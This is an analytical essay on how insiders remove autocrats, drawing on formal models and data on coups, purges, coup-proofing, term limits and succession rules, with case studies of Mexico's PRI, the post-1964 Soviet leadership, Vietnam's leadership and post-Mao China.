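Despite these obstacles, insiders depose more autocrats than anyone else. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 autocrats who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish what happened in 303 of those cases.

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68% |
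| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Coups account for 68% of autocrats' exits only when the count leaves out those who died naturally or left through an election, a hereditary succession or a regular vote by a ruling body. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of all changes of leader in dictatorships broke official rules or conventions. If so, coups account for roughly 45% of all changes. About a third of all changes involved open violence.

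Coups are also hard to distinguish from regular votes. Svolik classes Khrushchev's fall in 1964 as a coup, although the Central Committee had the formal right to accept his resignation. If a party can dismiss its leader by a routine vote, a count of coups may miss those dismissals, even though they are the cases in which an internal check works best.

The count also covers only rulers who fell. About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, and nobody knows how many plotters gave up or were caught before they could try. The count doesn't record why insiders acted either, so a general who deposes a president to avoid being dismissed counts the same as a politburo that deposes a leader for causing a famine.

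### How a ruler gains power in small steps

Insiders who can remove a ruler may gradually lose that ability. In Svolik's theory, no court or other independent authority can force a ruler to share power as he promised, so only the threat of rebellion can effectively deter him from breaking that promise. But rebellion is risky, and insiders may not think a single appointment or a minor change of procedure justifies it. A ruler who gets away with several such moves may become too strong to challenge.

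Suppose the insiders hold 60 of 100 units of power, and the chance that a rebellion succeeds equals their share, or 60%. A successful rebellion leaves them with 80 units, since the fighting destroys the rest, and a failed one leaves them with nothing. Rebelling is worth an average of 48 units to them (0.6 × 80), so they would rebel if the ruler tried to cut their share to 33 at once.

Suppose the ruler takes only 10 units. The insiders accept this because they still have 50, and rebelling is worth only 48. With 50 units, a rebellion is worth only 40 to them, so he can take another 9 and leave them with 41. Rebelling is then worth about 33, so he can take 8 more. After three steps the insiders have 33 units, a share they would have fought to avoid at the start, and a rebellion would now fail two times out of three.

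Insiders who saw where this was leading would rebel at the first step, so the theory also assumes uncertainty. They may not know whether the ruler is replacing a police chief to gain power or because the man is incompetent, and they can't be sure that a rebellion would work. Svolik concludes that most autocracies are either contested or established. In a contested autocracy, insiders can still threaten the ruler, if imperfectly. An established autocrat has escaped that threat and usually leaves office for reasons unrelated to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein. Few rulers get this far, because each step on the way could provoke a rebellion. Svolik cites historians who say that Mao listened to interests within the system before 1958 but later overrode them, as he did at Lushan.

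Svolik argues that committees with regular meetings and clear rules can help insiders by making it harder for the ruler to hide what he is doing. But Boix and Svolik (2009) find that such bodies support power-sharing only while the threat of rebellion remains credible. Members can learn through a politburo that the ruler has broken the rules, but they still need the means to punish him.

### When do rulers purge their colleagues?

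Many rulers weaken their colleagues openly, so secrecy cannot fully explain why insiders fail to stop them. Saddam Hussein announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) explains why insiders might watch a purge and do nothing.

In her model, a coup would succeed with probability q₁ now and q₂ later if the ruler left the insiders alone. A purge of size c takes effect only after a delay, and reduces the later chance to q₂/(1 + c). The insiders put up with it as long as they will be at least as strong afterwards as they are now, which means that

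c ≤ q₂/q₁ − 1.

If insiders have a 20% chance of removing the ruler now and would have a 50% chance later without a purge, the ruler can choose a purge of size up to 1.5 in the model, which would cut the later chance to 20%. If insiders are already at full strength, any purge gives them a reason to strike at once. In the model, rulers therefore purge when the danger of a coup is low, although they need protection most when it is high.

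Some rulers have mistimed a move against insiders. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief and arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

Sudduth tested the prediction on all 438 leaders of 111 autocracies between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to identify purges of officers and of the civilians in charge of the security forces. Leaders carried out a purge in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule, or one year in ten. Leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of another coup at first, and purged most often in that period. Purges in general became more likely as the estimated risk of a coup fell.

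This is good evidence that rulers choose when to purge, but weaker evidence against Svolik's emphasis on secrecy, since a purge reported in the newspapers is not secret. Sudduth also left out ten countries, including North Korea and East Germany, because she could not find enough information about them.

After a coup, the new ruler often soon purges the people who helped him take power. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power between 1948 and 2000 in coups that replaced the whole regime. Civilians were more likely to lose their posts than men backed by troops or police, but within the armed group, the leading plotters were at greater risk than the rest. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in 1968 with two generals, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, and removed both from their posts within a few years. An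 insider who considers deposing a ruler therefore has reason to fear being purged even if the attempt succeeds.

Nyrup found that autocracies normally replace 23% of their cabinet ministers in a year, but 37% after a failed coup. Once he allowed for other differences, the increase was between 7 and 11 percentage points. Defence ministers and other senior figures were at particular risk, while ministers with more than twelve years' experience were no more likely than usual to be replaced. Since even uninvolved ministers can lose their jobs because of a failed plot, they have a reason to report any plot they hear of.

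### Other ways to prevent a coup

Purges are one form of coup-proofing, which is anything a ruler does to make it harder for insiders to act together against him.

A ruler can make a coup harder by creating rival security forces. Saddam Hussein had a regular army, a Republican Guard to watch it and a Special Republican Guard to watch both, each with its own command. A plotter in one force then had to win over the others or fight them. In Moscow in 1957 and 1964, by contrast, the army and the KGB took the same side, and that side won both times. Dividing the forces protects the ruler but tends to weaken the country against foreign enemies, because forces that do not trust one another fight badly.

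A ruler can also move officials around so that none of them builds a following, as Touré did with his defence ministers in Guinea, but they then leave each post before they have learned the job. But not every reshuffle is a defence against a coup. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers tend to confuse purges with reshuffles, and note that much of the politics among autocratic elites is mundane and peaceful.

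Divide and rule works on groups rather than individuals. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier set out the logic in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), a model of rulers such as Mobutu who rob nearly everyone. Suppose two groups each pay the ruler 20 a year, and they can depose him only if both take part. If one group rebels, he offers the other a bribe, which he pays for out of the rebels' taxes and his income from oil or foreign aid. The second group must choose between the bribe and an end to the payments, which would be worth

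20 / (1 − δ),

where δ is again the value today of one dollar next year. If δ is 0.5, this comes to 40. A ruler who can raise 45 will be able to buy the group off. Each group knows this, so neither rebels, and he never has to pay. If δ is 0.9, freedom from the ruler is worth 200, and he can't afford the bribe. Divide and rule therefore works best where people have little confidence in the future and the ruler has money of his own. Foreign aid meant to help a country may make its ruler harder to remove.

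A ruler may also prefer loyal ministers to able ones. Egorov and Sonin explain in a 2011 model why he often can't have both. An able minister is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed. Suppose 30% of plots are strong enough to win, and a minister gains 10 by joining a winning plot and loses 10 by joining a losing one. A minister who can't tell which plots are strong expects to lose 4 by joining one (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10), so he stays loyal, while a minister who can tell joins every strong plot. The ruler is therefore safer with the less able minister, and weak rulers have the most reason to choose one because they face more strong plots.

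Choosing loyal ministers over competent ones is probably the defence that does the most damage to error correction. A minister who can't tell whether a plot is likely to succeed may not recognise a failing harvest either. The ruler then hears less about his mistakes, and the people who could replace him are less able to judge whether they should. Ministers chosen for their loyalty may also not stay loyal. Khrushchev promoted Brezhnev to full membership of the Presidium for supporting him in 1957, and Brezhnev helped remove him in 1964.

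### When does removal make things worse?

A coup may remove a bad ruler and still leave the country worse off. Nyrup compared economic growth in the three years before and the three years after 104 successful coups. On average, the coups had no detectable effect on growth, but the effect depended on how many ministers lost their posts along with the ruler.

When the whole cabinet stayed, coups were associated with annual growth about 4 percentage points higher. This gain shrank by about half a point for every tenth of the cabinet that the new ruler replaced, and disappeared when he replaced about four-fifths of it. Replacing more than that was associated with slightly lower growth. This agrees with Besley and Kudamatsu's view that removing a leader works best when the ruling group stays in power.

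The estimate of 4 points is probably too high. Most of the cabinet kept their posts in only 19 of the 104 cases, and the benefit was statistically significant only when the new ruler replaced less than 15% of the cabinet. The benefit was not significant when Nyrup compared one or two years on each side of the coup instead of three. Insiders may also be more likely to act in a slump, in which case some of the later growth would have come anyway. And a cabinet may survive because the country is stable, and that stability would help the economy whoever was in charge.

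Coups that bring in an entirely new group are common. In data on 280 autocratic regimes, Geddes and colleagues found that about half of regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (2016), by George Derpanopoulos and three of the same researchers, found that coups against autocracies were followed by new autocracies more often than by democracies, and that state violence against citizens tended to rise. Plotters often strike when a country is already in turmoil, so the coups may not have caused all of the violence. But a new ruling group has enemies in the old one and few established ways of controlling them, which gives it more reason to use force.

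A coup that replaces only the leader avoids much of this danger. Khrushchev retired on a pension, and his colleagues kept their posts. However, such a coup can weaken insiders' power to remove the next leader, because he knows how his predecessor fell. In *Coup d'état in KGB style?*, Sniegon and Pivovarov (2024) describe how Brezhnev strengthened his position by limiting the control mechanisms that Khrushchev had introduced. Brezhnev had taken office under a promise of collective leadership, and he stayed until he died in 1982.

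## Do term limits and collective leadership make rulers replaceable?

If the Soviet Communist Party had limited its leader to two five-year terms, Brezhnev would have left office in 1974 without anyone needing to plot against him. Some autocracies have term limits. Others divide the top offices among several people so that none becomes too strong to replace. Either arrangement could spare insiders the risks that the plotters of 1957 and 1964 took.

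A term limit requires a ruler to leave on a set date regardless of performance, so it is not an internal check in the sense used so far.

### Removal by the calendar

Term limits can make good policy less likely. In the worked example based on Besley and Kudamatsu's model, where 30% of potential leaders are good, the threat of dismissal can raise the chance of good policy in the first period to 93%. If every leader must leave after one period whatever he does, a bad leader can no longer earn a longer stay by behaving well, so he always takes his rent, and the chance of good policy falls to 30%.

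Where insiders are too afraid to dismiss anyone, the limit does no such harm, because a bad leader takes his rent anyway. The chance of good policy in any one period is 30% with or without the limit. But without the limit, a bad leader stays indefinitely, so the chance of bad policy in four periods running is 70%. With the limit, if the ruling group can hand over power safely and picks a new leader at random each period, that chance falls to 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

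Term limits are therefore most useful where insiders can't remove a ruler for failing, and most harmful where they can. A possible compromise is to make a second term depend on the insiders' approval, so that the ruler has something to lose during the first. The calculation assumes that each leader is unconnected to the previous one, which is untrue if the outgoing ruler chooses his successor.

### A date that everyone knows

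A term limit can also help insiders act together. In the previous section's example, a minister would join a plot only if he thought its chance of success was above 83%, and that depended on what he expected the other ministers to do. Ministers can hardly disagree about whether a six-year term has ended, as they might about whether a bad harvest is the ruler's fault or whether his new police chief is a threat to them. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, call a term limit a bright-line rule because it is easy to tell when a president has broken it. Each minister also knows that the others have noticed. Even if the ministers have gained no soldiers, they will act if this raises the chance of success they all expect from 60% to 90%.

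A fixed end date also makes it safer to prepare for a succession. When a ruler has to leave in two years, two generals can discuss his successor without it being a conspiracy, as it would be under a ruler with no set term.

Term limits also give ambitious insiders a reason to wait. Suppose a minister values the top office at 100. A coup has a 40% chance of winning it for him, and failure would leave him 50 worse off, so the attempt is worth 10 to him (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50). If the ruler will never leave, a coup is the minister's best option. If the office will be vacant in a few years and he has a one-in-five chance of getting it, waiting is worth up to 20, and he will probably wait. Versteeg and colleagues cite research that makes this argument and conclude that term limits can prolong a regime while ending its leaders' careers. The same incentive may protect a ruler who fails halfway through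 his term, because his likely successors have more to lose by moving early.

### Why would a ruler accept a limit?

Autocrats usually have a large say in the rules that bind them, so a ruler needs a motive to accept a limit. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that the motive comes from his need for supporters before he takes power. People who fight for a leader expect a reward afterwards. Once he has won, he can do without most of them until the next challenge, so he is tempted not to pay them. If they foresee this, they won't fight for him.

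In Myerson's numerical example, whoever rules an island collects 90 a year. Challengers arrive at random, once every five years on average, and each side brings captains to the battle. Fighting costs a captain 5, and equal sides have equal chances of winning. If captains discount future income at 5% a year, they will fight in an even battle only for a salary of at least

5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5 a year,

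where 0.2 is the yearly rate of challenges and 0.5 is the chance of winning. In equilibrium every contender has 30 captains, so the ruler pays out 75 a year and keeps 15.

The income the leader keeps after paying his captains is worth 100 to him, allowing for the risk of defeat. If he stops paying them, he can keep the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives and finds him without an army, which is worth 360. If the captains can only punish him by deserting at the next challenge, they should expect him to cheat, and none will join him. But if they meet regularly, hear of any broken promise and can depose him at once, he gains nothing by cheating and will pay them. Just before his first battle, such a court is worth 50 to him, because it gives him an even chance of winning something worth 100, while without it he would have no captains and be sure to lose.

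The court restrains the ruler because its members can talk to one another. A ruler who deals with each supporter separately can cheat one without the others finding out. Myerson notes that at court, even a courtier's unexpected absence may alert the others.

Such a court could enforce a ruler's promise to leave after six years so that others get a turn. But Myerson's captains punish a ruler only for breaking promises to them. He could let the peasants starve and remain safe as long as he paid his court on time.

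Myerson also considers captains who rule as equals, without a leader. Each newcomer must then receive a full share of the revenue rather than the minimum salary, so members prefer a small group. With the same numbers, such groups would settle at 18 members. A group facing a single leader with 30 captains would want only 22 members, which would give it about a 39% chance of winning. This disadvantage may be one reason why collective leaderships so often end with one man in control, though the model describes battles between rival groups rather than intrigue within a committee.

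### Mexico under the PRI

The Mexican Revolution began in 1910 as a revolt against Porfirio Díaz, who had ruled for most of the previous 34 years, and "no re-election" was one of its slogans. In the 1920s Congress relaxed the ban on re-election so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. In March 1929 Plutarco Elías Calles, who had left the presidency a few months earlier, founded the party that later became the PRI. Congress restored the ban in 1933, and no president since has served more than one six-year term.

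Calles at first governed through the presidents who followed him. Lázaro Cárdenas, who took office in 1934, ended this. He removed Calles's supporters from the army and the government, and in 1936 he put Calles on a plane to the United States. Cárdenas left office on time in 1940. Around 1951, allies of President Miguel Alemán suggested that he might stay longer, but they dropped the idea after Cárdenas and other senior figures opposed it. Versteeg and colleagues count eleven PRI presidents between 1938 and 2000. All won multiparty elections, though critics accused the party of buying votes, controlling the media and undermining the opposition.

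The outgoing president chose the party's next candidate, usually from his own cabinet. Mexicans called this the *dedazo*, the pointing of the finger. Since the party's candidate always won, the president in effect chose his successor. He dominated the party for six years, then had to hand it over to a successor who no longer depended on him.

This arrangement corrected some errors, because a new president had less reason to defend his predecessor's policies. José López Portillo borrowed heavily against Mexico's expected oil revenue. In August 1982 his government announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and in September he nationalised the banks. Miguel de la Madrid, who succeeded him in December, cut spending and began to open the economy to foreign trade. A later PRI president returned the banks to private ownership.

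Such corrections had to wait for the end of a term, however bad things were. In October 1968, government forces fired on a student demonstration at Tlatelolco in Mexico City. Estimates of the number killed range from dozens to several hundred. President Gustavo Díaz Ordaz served the remaining two years of his term and chose as his successor Luis Echeverría, who had been interior minister at the time of the killings.

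The fixed date may also have caused some policy errors, because a president near the end of his term could leave painful decisions to his successor. The peso collapsed around the change of president in 1976, 1982 and 1994. In 1994 Carlos Salinas defended the exchange rate until he left office. Ernesto Zedillo's government devalued the peso less than three weeks after taking over, and a deep recession followed. Debt, oil prices and, in 1994, a rebellion and two political murders also contributed to the crises, so the fixed term probably explains their timing better than their size.

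The single-term limit did not remove the party from power. When critics within the PRI objected to the *dedazo* in the late 1980s, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, left the party and ran against its candidate in the 1988 election. The PRI claimed victory after a count that much of the country considered fraudulent, and held the presidency for another twelve years.

### The Soviet leadership after 1964

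The Soviet leaders who removed Khrushchev divided the top offices rather than setting a term limit. Khrushchev had been both party leader and premier, and the Central Committee decided that nobody should hold the two posts together again. Brezhnev took charge of the party and Alexei Kosygin of the government, and in 1965 Podgorny became head of state.

They also gave officials secure jobs, a policy Brezhnev called "trust in cadres" (party staff). Many ministers and regional party chiefs kept their posts for a decade or more. The average age of the Politburo's full members rose from about 60 in late 1964 to about 70 in 1982. Over the same period, Mexico had two full presidencies and nearly all of a third.

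Secure jobs made the leadership stable, but they also weakened insiders' motive to remove a failing leader. In the worked example, insiders who are certain that their group will keep power each gain 3 by replacing such a leader. An insider may easily lose more than that if the current leader guarantees him a job for life. Brezhnev was seriously ill from the mid-1970s and often unable to do much work, yet his colleagues kept him. A sick leader who left them all in their jobs threatened them less than an energetic new one.

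Policy changed slowly too. In 1965 Kosygin introduced a reform that gave factory managers more freedom and judged them partly on profit. The ministries resisted it because they stood to lose control over the factories. By the early 1970s little of the reform was left. Western estimates put economic growth at about 5% a year in the late 1960s and about 2% in the late 1970s. Younger leaders might not have prevented the slowdown, since the planned economy had deeper problems, and high oil prices after 1973 made those problems easier to ignore. But changing the system would have meant dismissing or demoting many of the officials the leaders depended on.

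The division of offices eroded as well. Brezhnev removed his rivals from the Politburo a few at a time, and in 1977 he forced Podgorny out as head of state and took the post. In December 1979 a handful of men around him decided to send troops into Afghanistan, and the other Politburo members added their signatures.

After Brezhnev died in November 1982, the Politburo chose Yuri Andropov, who was 68, and then, in 1984, Konstantin Chernenko, who was 72. Each died within about fifteen months of taking office. The Politburo did not turn to a younger man until March 1985, when it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54.

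### How often do presidents evade term limits?

Mexico's presidents left when the constitution required it, but many other presidents have tried to stay. Versteeg and colleagues examined 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's permitted time in office ran out. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, six of them meant to benefit a past or future president rather than the one in office. That is about a quarter of the occasions, although they describe it as a third. The share is about half when they exclude the most secure democracies.

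| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

No president simply ignored the constitution. Amending it was the most common strategy, but 15 of the 40 attempts failed, mostly because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament building. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court to stop an attempt, while courts helped in 30% of the cases where the president stayed in office.

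Insiders can matter too. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba's supporters campaigned aggressively to let him run for a third term. He abandoned the plan the day before his bill was due in parliament because he realised it might be defeated.

These figures are better evidence about weak democracies than about closed autocracies, since leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. Where the state can suppress protest, whether a limit holds depends much more on the insiders. The survey can't measure deterrence. Some presidents who left on time would have stayed if they had expected to succeed, and others were probably glad to go.

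Successors seem to be hard to control. Vladimir Putin controlled Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012, but four of the six attempts failed, as Calles's had in Mexico. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that even a handpicked successor may be free to change course.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that only requires a temporary break from office, because they can hope to return. They add that the break gives other political forces time to grow. But a leader may keep control during the break, as Putin did. Russia's constitution then barred only a third consecutive term, so he could comply by becoming prime minister and return to the presidency four years later.

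### Do succession rules protect rulers or replace them?

A succession rule determines who takes over when the ruler goes, or how insiders choose that person. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein find in *Countering Coups* that such rules protect dictators from coup attempts. Insiders with good prospects under the rules would rather wait than plot, so a plotter finds it harder to recruit them. Autocrats still have reason to distrust succession rules, because a named heir gains followers and has a motive to remove the ruler early.

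In a working paper, Sharman suggests that autocrats name a successor only when the danger of a coup is already low, since otherwise the successor could use his new position to overthrow them. Coups would then be rarer under succession rules even if the rules prevented none.

Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that a constitutional rule must both make coups less likely while the old ruler is in office and give the designated successor enough power to take over when the ruler goes. The collapse of Touré's regime in Guinea, described earlier, shows why the successor's power matters. His party had a procedure for choosing a successor, but he had left no colleague strong enough to take over.

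Meng made a more general form of this argument earlier, in *Accessing the state* (2019), which uses a formal model to show that institutions restrain an autocrat only if they give other members of the elite real access to the state, such as important government posts. Unlike a member of a powerless council, a defence minister who controls appointments and budgets can resist the ruler later.

Precedent may matter as well as written rules. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) covers 258 non-monarchic autocrats since the Second World War. When a ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from that party too. Insiders with no experience of choosing a ruler through a party accepted the incumbent's son as heir, apparently because they feared a leadership struggle.

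*Institutions as Insurance*, an unpublished economics paper by Shah, reports much larger effects, using data on 1,459 changes of leader in 160 countries. Its main test covers 59 leaders who died in office. Where succession was more "institutionalised" than in the median case, 2 of 30 successors (6.7%) later lost power irregularly, for instance in a coup, compared with 13 of 29 (44.8%) in the other cases.

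These percentages are poor evidence about succession rules in autocracies. Shah's index gives equal weight to how democratic a country is and how well organised its parties are, but does not record whether a succession rule exists. The 59 cases also include democracies, where irregular removals are rare. A related test that needed the data on parties had only 27 cases, so those data seem to be missing for more than half of the deaths.

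In a separate comparison of autocracies alone, Shah found that a score one standard deviation higher on the succession index was associated with a 28% lower risk of irregular removal, after accounting for how competitive elections were. But fewer irregular removals do not necessarily mean better government, because some of the rulers who stayed may have deserved to go. When Shah matched similar autocracies with high and low scores on a broader index of institutions, their economies grew at almost the same rate, 3.67% and 3.65% a year.

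### Vietnam's four pillars

Vietnam's Communist Party long divided power among the party's general secretary, the state president, the prime minister and the chair of the National Assembly. DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026) describes how this system of "four pillars", together with customs about retirement age, made it harder for one person to dominate. When the president died in 2018, the general secretary, Nguyễn Phú Trọng, took over that post as well and held both until 2021. That year he began a third term as party leader, although the custom was to serve no more than two. He died in office in 2024, aged 80.

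By then Trọng's anti-corruption campaign had removed hundreds of officials, and two presidents and a chairman of the National Assembly lost their posts between January 2023 and May 2024. Tô Lâm, who had been one of the campaign's main enforcers as minister of public security, became president in May 2024 and general secretary in August.

He did not keep both posts for long. In October 2024 he handed the presidency to Lương Cường, an army general, after what DW describes as pressure to step back. Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024) noted that Vietnam was then the only communist state that kept the presidency and the party leadership separate. His colleagues could evidently still limit his power, even though he led the party and had recently run the police.

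The party congress gave Tô Lâm a full term as general secretary in January 2026, and on 7 April the National Assembly also elected him president for five years. All 495 deputies present voted for him, according to Reuters' *Vietnam's top leader To Lam wins state presidency* (2026). This was the first time since Vietnam's economic reforms began four decades ago that one person had held both posts from the start of a term. In earlier cases, one leader took on both posts to fill a vacancy, as Nguyen (2026) points out in *Can Vietnam's powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?*

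VietNamNet's *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Tô Lâm presented Lương Cường and the former prime minister, Phạm Minh Chính, with their retirement papers. So senior leaders still retire in an orderly way, but Vietnam's most powerful man hands out the decisions. Analysts interviewed by DW disagree about how far the change goes. One warned that checks within the party might stop working and that leaders would hear less dissent. Another stressed that Vietnam has seen nothing like Xi Jinping's removal of senior generals in China.

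### Do rules only reflect who is strong?

Rules about terms and offices may last only while nobody is powerful enough to break them, and so have no effect of their own. Under much the same rules, Vietnam's Tô Lâm had to give up the presidency in October 2024 but won it in April 2026. Brezhnev likewise took the office of head of state once he was strong enough. *The rise predicts the fall* (2018) gives this view some support. It finds that, outside democracies, rulers who displayed great strength in taking power were much less likely to be ousted than those who arrived through normal succession or a reshuffle of the elite. So a ruler who owes his post to orderly procedures may be easier to remove because he was weaker to begin with.

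Mexico is hard to explain in this way. Its presidents dominated the party, the army and Congress, yet for six decades each of them left on time. They lost power at the end of their terms partly because everyone expected them to leave, so the term limit helped enforce itself. In a president's sixth year, officials had more to gain by pleasing his successor, and a president who wanted to stay would have lost their support just when he needed it.

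Dragu and Polborn (2021) describe a similar mechanism among the administrators who carry out a ruler's orders. If administrators could be punished for illegal acts after the ruler falls, they will put less effort into illegal policies. He may then prefer a lawful policy that they carry out well to an unlawful one that they carry out badly. But an administrator's best choice depends on what the others do, so the same law may restrain a ruler if administrators expect one another to put in little effort, and fail if they expect one another to obey. Where the balance of force allows either outcome, a clear rule that people have obeyed before can determine which one occurs.

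The behaviour of presidents who try to overstay also suggests that rules matter. None of those in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues simply ignored term limits. They tried to change or reinterpret the constitution, and a third of the attempts failed.

How well a term limit constrains a ruler depends on the procedure for changing it. A president who needs a parliamentary supermajority or a referendum may lose the vote, but in a one-party state the ruler often leads the body that decides. Vietnam's party statutes limit the general secretary to two consecutive terms, a limit the party set aside for Trọng in 2021. *Party Statutes must be practical, future-ready* (Viet Nam News, 2026) reports that a committee met for the first time in August 2026 to consider amending those statutes, with Tô Lâm chairing.

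## How far did China's leadership norms after Mao bind its rulers?

In China, as in Vietnam, anyone who wanted to limit the ruler had to act through the party he led. Mao Zedong ruled until he died in September 1976. He had Liu Shaoqi, an intended successor, imprisoned, and Liu died in custody. Another intended successor, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged plot. The leaders who followed Mao remembered how he had crushed criticism at Lushan, and many had suffered in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign of 1966 to 1976 against officials of his own party.

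### What did Deng and his colleagues build?

Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was China's most powerful politician from late 1978 until his health failed in the mid-1990s. In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, a speech to the Politburo on 18 August, Deng (1980) complained that party committees had taken over decisions of every kind and were themselves controlled by their first secretaries. He also objected that leaders held their posts for life and that China had no regular way to demote, retire or remove officials. He wanted leaders to hold fewer posts at once, the party to leave administration to the government, and older leaders to make way for younger ones.

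Deng did not propose a way for colleagues to dismiss the top leader. In September 1986 he praised the existing system for allowing quick decisions and warned that too much emphasis on checks and balances could cause problems. He seems to have wanted to prevent another Mao without making himself easier to remove.

The limits that he and his successors introduced were strictest for the least powerful posts.

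| Post | Limit on time in office | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| State president | Two consecutive five-year terms | Article 79 of the 1982 constitution |
| General secretary of the party | None | – |
| Chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army | None | – |
| Politburo members | Retirement at 70 from 1997 and at 68 from 2002 | Unwritten |
| Lower-ranking officials | Fixed retirement ages and two five-year terms in any post | Written |

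The presidency was largely ceremonial, and Deng never held it. Its term limit began to matter for the ruler only in 1993, when Jiang Zemin, who already led the party and the Military Commission, also became president. *Burying Deng* (Czin 2025) attributes this combination largely to Deng's efforts to strengthen Jiang. A leader who had to give up the presidency after ten years now had a reason to give up his other posts too, but no rule required him to. According to *China in Xi’s “New Era”* (Shirk 2018), advisers to Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party's constitution, but he never did.

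Leaders introduced the retirement ages partly to remove rivals. Qiao Shi, a rival of Jiang's, was forced out in 1997 under an age limit of 70, although Jiang was 71 and stayed. Another rival, Li Ruihuan, had to leave in 2002 under a lower limit of 68. But a rule that a leader introduces for selfish reasons can still bind later leaders. In 2017 Xi Jinping's close ally Wang Qishan had to leave the Politburo because he was over 68.

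The party also began to meet on schedule. Under Mao, more than a decade once passed between party congresses. Since 1982 the party's constitution has required a congress every five years and at least one meeting a year of the Central Committee, which now has about 200 full members. Congresses kept to this timetable even after the crisis of 1989.

The Politburo Standing Committee, an inner group of five to nine people who divided the work among themselves, held day-to-day power. In the 1980s this division limited even the top officeholders. Fewsmith (2021) writes in *Balances, Norms and Institutions* that Zhao Ziyang, as premier, could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, and that Hu Yaobang, as general secretary, could not control the party's propaganda department. Shirk writes that under Hu Jintao, senior leaders ran their own policy areas and built their own networks of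 supporters. This made it hard for one man to dominate, but it also made failure harder to punish, because a general secretary could fairly say that somebody else was responsible for a failing policy.

Czin also describes a tacit agreement not to prosecute current or former members of the Standing Committee or the Military Commission for corruption. He infers it from the absence of such cases before Xi. Like the pension in the earlier example, this agreement would have made leaving office safer, but it also protected corrupt leaders.

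### Who removed Hua, Hu and Zhao?

Besley and Kudamatsu argue that China after Mao fits their model well. The Politburo could change the party's leader, and people outside the party had no say in the outcome, so the continuity probability was close to 1. As evidence that the Politburo used this power, they cite the fall of three leaders between 1980 and 1989.

Hua Guofeng was Mao's own choice as successor, and led the party, the government and the army. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that he lost power because the Politburo disliked his attempt to continue Mao's policies. But the Politburo's membership changed between appointing him and accepting his resignation. Four of Deng's supporters joined it in December 1978, and four of Hua's left it in February 1980. In a speech that August, Deng announced that Hua would hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang. In June 1981 Hua gave up the party leadership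 to Hu Yaobang and the Military Commission to Deng. If a challenger can first replace the members of the selectorate, their verdict on the leader is weak evidence of how he has performed.

Torigian doubts that policy decided the matter, as he does for the Soviet power struggles. In an interview, *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC* (2023), he says that Hua had wanted to bring Deng back into the leadership and did not think Deng stood for a programme he opposed. Hua could have resisted more, but did not want to put the party through another struggle. Torigian also thinks that Deng aimed the speech of August 1980 at Hua, to argue that being Mao's choice did not entitle him to stay. The speech helped Deng concentrate power in his own hands, although he may well have believed its criticism of concentrated power.

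Hu Yaobang lost his post as general secretary in January 1987, a year earlier than Besley and Kudamatsu say. Students had demonstrated in several cities the month before, and party elders thought he had been too tolerant of the protesters and of liberal intellectuals. Besley and Kudamatsu add that some Politburo members disliked his economic policies. He also had little support in the army. According to Czin, officers had scoffed at the idea of his leading the Military Commission. Deng had already turned against him when an enlarged session of the Politburo accepted his resignation. Elders who had no seats on the Politburo attended the session, and the party's constitution gave the choice of general secretary to the Central Committee.

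Zhao Ziyang, who replaced Hu Yaobang, began by acknowledging that he was not really in charge. Deng retired from the Central Committee at the 1987 congress but kept the Military Commission. At the new Central Committee's first meeting, Zhao asked members to agree that the Standing Committee would consult Deng on major problems and that Deng could convene its meetings. The members applauded and took no vote, according to the record quoted in ChinaFile's *Could Xi Jinping Stay in Power After He Retires*. Nathan (2003), in *Authoritarian Resilience*, reports that a secret Politburo resolution that year also gave two other elders, Chen Yun and Li Xiannian, the right to intervene.

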